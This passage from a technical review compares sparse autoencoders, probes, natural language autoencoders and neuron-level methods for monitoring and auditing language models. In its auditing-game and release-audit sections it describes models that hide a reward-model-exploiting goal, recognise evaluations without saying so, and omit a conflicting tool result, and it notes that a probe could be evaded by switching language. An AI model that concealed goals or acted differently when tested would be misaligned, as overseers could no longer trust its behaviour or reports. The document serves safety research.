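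A drop of 0.048 means that a probe puts about 49 pairs in 1,000 in the wrong order instead of about one. The reconstruction therefore leaves out information about harmful intent that matters on new prompts but hardly matters on familiar ones, so testing only on familiar prompts would not have revealed the problem.

This is good evidence of a fault in the dictionary, but it doesn't show whether features were missing or badly fitted. Smith and colleagues think both probably contributed. They also suggest two causes that would remain even with a perfect dictionary. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of a few concepts the model uses, and a dictionary may represent accidental patterns just as well as relevant ones.

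Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, replied that a sparse probe might generalise no better than an ordinary one even if an SAE decomposed activations perfectly. On this view, the trial tested whether classifiers improve when they rely on few concepts, not whether SAEs find the right concepts. Marks considers it fairer to let people read the feature descriptions and choose which features a probe may use. One of the DeepMind researchers answered that a result slightly below the linear probe would have been acceptable, but that such a large gap implied the SAEs had failed to find the right concepts.

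### A test on 113 datasets

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader comparison on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or basketball players. They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B. For each task, they trained a classifier on the 16 or 128 SAE features whose average strength differed most between the two answers. They compared this classifier with five standard methods applied to the activations.

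They tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had the standard methods. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and measured its performance on separate test data. With plenty of balanced data, this procedure selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. Choosing methods by test score would have made SAEs look better, because some would have won by luck.

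The researchers then made the tasks harder in ways that might favour SAEs. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and randomly mislabelled up to half of the examples. SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any of these tests. On eight datasets where the test examples were of a different kind from the training examples, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression, a standard linear probe.

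In one of those failures, a feature described as detecting mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations. It did not fire at all on the French phrase for "living room". The researchers had first suspected that the SAE probe was relying on irrelevant features, but removing those that a language model judged least relevant raised scores by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the tasks, far less than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar examples. The living-room feature itself was narrower than its description. If a feature used to detect a dangerous subject had the same fault, a user could avoid detection by writing in another language.

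Small dictionaries were probably not the main problem on these tasks. SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features gave similar results, while those with more active features per token did better. But most of the tasks involve fairly common concepts, so a larger dictionary might still matter for rare ones.

Anthropic researchers had earlier found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting biology-related misuse. They took each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When the latter tried this on 60 of their datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the activation probe was still using only the last token. They therefore tried a stronger one that learns which tokens to read:

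score = Σ aₜ(xₜ · v), where aₜ = e^(xₜ · q) / Σ e^(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation on token t, the direction q determines each token's weight, and v measures the concept. When the baseline could be either this probe or the last-token probe, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

The tests may still underrate SAEs. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* objected to using one layer for every task, because a concept could have a clear feature in another layer. Using the wrong layer would hurt a probe limited to a few features more than one that can use the whole activation.

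A linear probe is therefore the better first choice for a known concept with labelled examples. It also requires no dictionary. Once trained, a JumpReLU feature can take as little compute to run as a probe, but a TopK feature requires computing all the other features as well.

### Finding faults in datasets

SAEs were more useful when the researchers did not know what to look for. In an early version of the DeepMind trial, one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests seemed to detect question marks. The team realised that only the harmless requests included questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the main comparison. This also helped the linear probe, which could otherwise have learned the same shortcuts.

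Kantamneni and colleagues found similar faults. A feature that fired mostly on full stops scored 0.82 at telling AI-written texts from human ones, because the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. In a grammar dataset, sentences that strongly activated a feature for ungrammatical text were often labelled grammatical. When three language models voted on 1,000 of the sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. Where the label was wrong, the single feature predicted the corrected label considerably better than logistic regression did.

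However, simpler methods could find both problems. Logistic regression also picked out mislabelled sentences, and running the AI-text probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text showed that the probe responded most to punctuation. An SAE is still convenient because it splits a difference between two datasets into several described features, while one probe gives a single direction. Researchers can also inspect a dataset with an existing SAE trained on a different model.

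### The auditing game

Anthropic's 2025 auditing game tested discovery more directly. Researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who did not know the goal tried to find it. The goal was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with reward models, the programs that grade answers during training. The researchers trained the model on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 reward-model biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of them and conceal the reason.

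SAEs could extract the hidden goal, and researchers have cited this as evidence that SAEs are good at discovery. But Marks notes that searching the training data by meaning also worked well. An auditor with access to the training data may not need an SAE in such a case.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes later experiments in which AI agents played the game. The agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model but failed with one whose training text lacked the synthetic documents. The successful SAE may therefore have been mainly an elaborate way to search those documents.

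In a new version of the game, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the SAE only on general text. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 audited a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. To succeed, the agent had to find that the model knew its odd habits exploited errors in reward models. SAEs did not reliably improve the agent's success in any combination of tools. They revealed features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but no feature for the idea that connected them, so an auditor could find several habits without learning their cause.

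SAEs have had a modest published role in audits of released models. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic found that the model no longer misbehaved on the company's existing alignment tests, but had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the activations, the model misbehaved in about 8% of cases. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), SAEs did no better here than a direction calculated from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

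### What a find and a silence are worth

Nanda and colleagues conclude from such results that SAEs are powerful for unsupervised discovery, but that someone with a clear question should build a dataset to answer it. Their examples of discovery include features that show whether a model knows facts about a person or place, and signs that a model plans its words in advance. The toxic persona feature from OpenAI's study of emergent misalignment also fits this argument.

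Gaps in the dictionary do little harm to a search for hypotheses, but they become a serious problem when an auditor wants to conclude from an uneventful search that a model is safe. Suppose the auditor starts with a probability p that the model has a hidden problem, the dictionary has a relevant feature with probability c, and the auditor notices such a feature with probability r. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability of a problem after finding nothing is:

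p(1 − cr) / (1 − pcr)

With p = 10%, c = 60% and r = 80%, a search that finds nothing lowers the probability from 10% to 5.5%. If the problem is a rare concept and c is 5%, the probability falls only to 9.6%. In practice the auditor doesn't know c, so the search cannot support a precise claim of safety.

Finding something does not prove there is a problem either. If the first search (c = 60%) also raised a false alarm on 5% of sound models, a positive result would raise the probability of a problem from 10% to about 57%. But the auditor could then test the result, for instance by amplifying the feature or looking for matching training data, whereas an empty search leaves nothing similar to follow up.

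Marks thinks interpretability is most valuable for supervising a model's reasoning when nobody can collect examples that isolate the unwanted part. For instance, a model that predicts people's jobs from biographies may rely on gender. If the training data never separates gender from occupation, researchers cannot easily train a probe for gender alone, but they can read feature descriptions and switch off the gender features. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also works well. Marks accepts that this makes the experiment less impressive but still expects the approach to be useful where no such shortcut exists. The approach needs readable features for the unwanted concept, so absorption and missing features could make it fail.

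### DeepMind's change of approach

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues announced that their team would do less fundamental SAE research. They no longer expected SAEs to transform interpretability and thought the field had probably overinvested in them, though they did not call them useless. Their reasons included their own trial, other researchers' weak results in steering models and making them forget dangerous knowledge, and the fact that the clearest successes seemed narrow.

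By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues had turned this into a general policy called pragmatic interpretability. Under this policy, researchers choose a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a measurable task that tracks progress toward it, and try the simplest methods first. Nanda and colleagues regret judging much of their 2024 SAE work by reconstruction error and sparsity. Lower error was an improvement, but nobody knew how low it had to be for an SAE to be useful. DeepMind nevertheless released Gemma Scope 2 in 2025, so it still provides dictionaries to other researchers.

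### Describing activations in words

Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) replaces the dictionary with written descriptions. It uses two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. A verbaliser receives one activation h and writes a description z. A reconstructor, which sees only the description, produces an estimate R(z) of the activation. Training reduces the average of:

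‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor learns directly from this error. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that allow a better reconstruction. This objective does not require readable text, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on text summaries, then penalise the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting point. Their NLAs explain 60% to 80% of the variance in activations.

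In the new auditing game, agents with an NLA could find the root cause without access to the model's training data. The NLA had an advantage over the SAE because it started as a copy of the misaligned model, which already contained knowledge of the invented study. This advantage is legitimate, since auditors can also start an NLA from a copy of a real model, but the result does not show that general text alone was enough to learn the concept. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models.

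Anthropic also used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, to look for signs that the model recognised a test without mentioning it. On 10 of 16 evaluations, NLA descriptions indicated awareness of being tested in more than 5% of transcripts, and on seven of those 10 the model never stated this awareness. The rate on ordinary coding transcripts was 4%. But on a test involving blackmail, NLA descriptions indicated awareness less often than the model openly stated it. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses thousands of tokens long, and even tokens next to the open statements often gave no sign of awareness. The absence of a concept from NLA descriptions is therefore also weak evidence that the model isn't representing it.

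NLA descriptions also contain many false details, and their error rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a passage about Korean history, one description included a source that wasn't in the passage. Broad themes are more reliable than specific claims, and a claim is more reliable if it recurs across several tokens. An SAE has less room for fabricated details because its encoder is a simple calculation on the activation, although people can still misread its features.

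The other main drawback is the amount of computation NLAs need. The reinforcement-learning stage for Gemma 3 27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips. An NLA then writes about 500 tokens for each activation, which takes about 2.7 × 10¹³ operations at two operations per weight per token. A million-feature SAE on the same model needs about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ operations to compute all its readings, roughly 2,500 times fewer. NLAs can therefore describe selected passages, but describing every token a model processes would take about 500 times as much computation as running the model.

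Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team has moved away from its long-standing aim of fully decomposing models and now concentrates on safety work that could be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Full decomposition proved difficult, while newer models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect activations. Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that turn activations into text, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary defence.

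Another Anthropic tool, the Jacobian lens, uses gradients to translate activations into the words they make more likely. Anthropic described an improved version in October 2026. It still needs only one linear map per layer, so it takes much less compute to run than an NLA. However, it can only output tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and a rare behaviour may not correspond to any single token.

### Returning to single neurons

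A more radical alternative is to do without a learned dictionary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that most neurons are already readable. In the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. (A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activity.)

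Earlier findings were very different. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied in 2023, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models, and argues that many neurons that seem to mix unrelated ideas have gradually extended a single one. For instance, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". When Cammarata retrained an old image model with ordinary design improvements, the share of neurons in its last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99–100%.

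The percentages for language models depend on how many weak activations are included and how closely related two uses must be to count as one. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata presents the estimates, which come from preliminary audits, as a rough guide.

In November 2026, Anthropic researchers also reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. This helps with interpreting a neuron in a particular context, but it does not by itself rule out superposition, which works best when concepts that share a neuron rarely occur together.

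testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questions whether the neuron results would hold on jailbreaks, nonsense text or patterns that a model has to learn from its prompt. The post also describes another Goodfire result, in which removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model raised its loss by only 2.9%. This suggests that a few neurons do most of the work on a typical token. As with SAE reconstruction, though, a small rise in average loss could hide the loss of a rare concept.

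Neurons need no dictionary training, but they still need labels. A model with 64 layers of 25,000 neurons has 3.2 million poles, two per neuron, which would cost about $16,000 to label at the earlier price of $5,000 per million. Neurons also leave out part of what a residual-stream SAE covers, because attention layers write to the stream too. Cammarata finds that when a network has less capacity, its neurons cover broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds, so a dangerous concept might have no neuron of its own.

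### Improving SAEs

Researchers who still work on SAEs can point to progress on specific faults. Smith and colleagues consider Matryoshka SAEs a substantial improvement on absorption. They also changed the JumpReLU penalty to discourage features that fire too often. If feature i fires on a share pᵢ of tokens, a penalty of this kind is proportional to:

Σ (pᵢ + pᵢ²/p₀)

The ordinary L0 penalty has only the first term. With p₀ = 10%, the second term adds 10% to the penalty for a feature that fires on 1% of tokens, but makes the penalty six times as large for a feature that fires on half of them. The new penalty largely removed very frequent features and made reconstruction slightly worse. But frequent features can represent something real, and the researchers agreed with a reader who objected that splitting them up might make the dictionary less faithful to the model.

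Newer SAE designs have not yet clearly improved detection. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight upward trend in probing scores that was not statistically significant. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* says a future form of SAE could still be useful for monitoring even if current ones are not.

Each approach eases some of the problems of present SAEs and keeps others:

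| Approach | Cost | Coverage | Readability | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Very low once labelled examples exist | Only concepts somebody has named | Intended meaning is known, but the probe may use a shortcut | Needs retesting; retraining is cheap |
| NLA | High to train and very high per token | No fixed list, but descriptions can omit things | Immediate, with many false details | Seems to transfer between versions, with little testing |
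| Single neurons | No dictionary to train; labelling remains | All neurons are available, but rare concepts may lack their own | High by Goodfire's estimate; depends on thresholds and texts | Neurons come from the current model; old labels may be wrong |
| Improved SAE | Fewer wasted features; large dictionaries remain expensive | Less absorption; rare concepts can still be missing | Better for some features | Still needs updating and relabelling |

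Auditors can also use one interpretability tool to check another. During the Opus 4.6 audit, Anthropic gave the model a calculation with the correct answer 491 and rigged a software tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool. The researchers then traced how SAE features influenced the reply. They found that features for numbers ending in 91 were already active before the tool ran and had outweighed a feature for the tool's answer. The researchers could settle this question with an SAE that did not cover everything in the model, because the NLA descriptions had already indicated what to look for.
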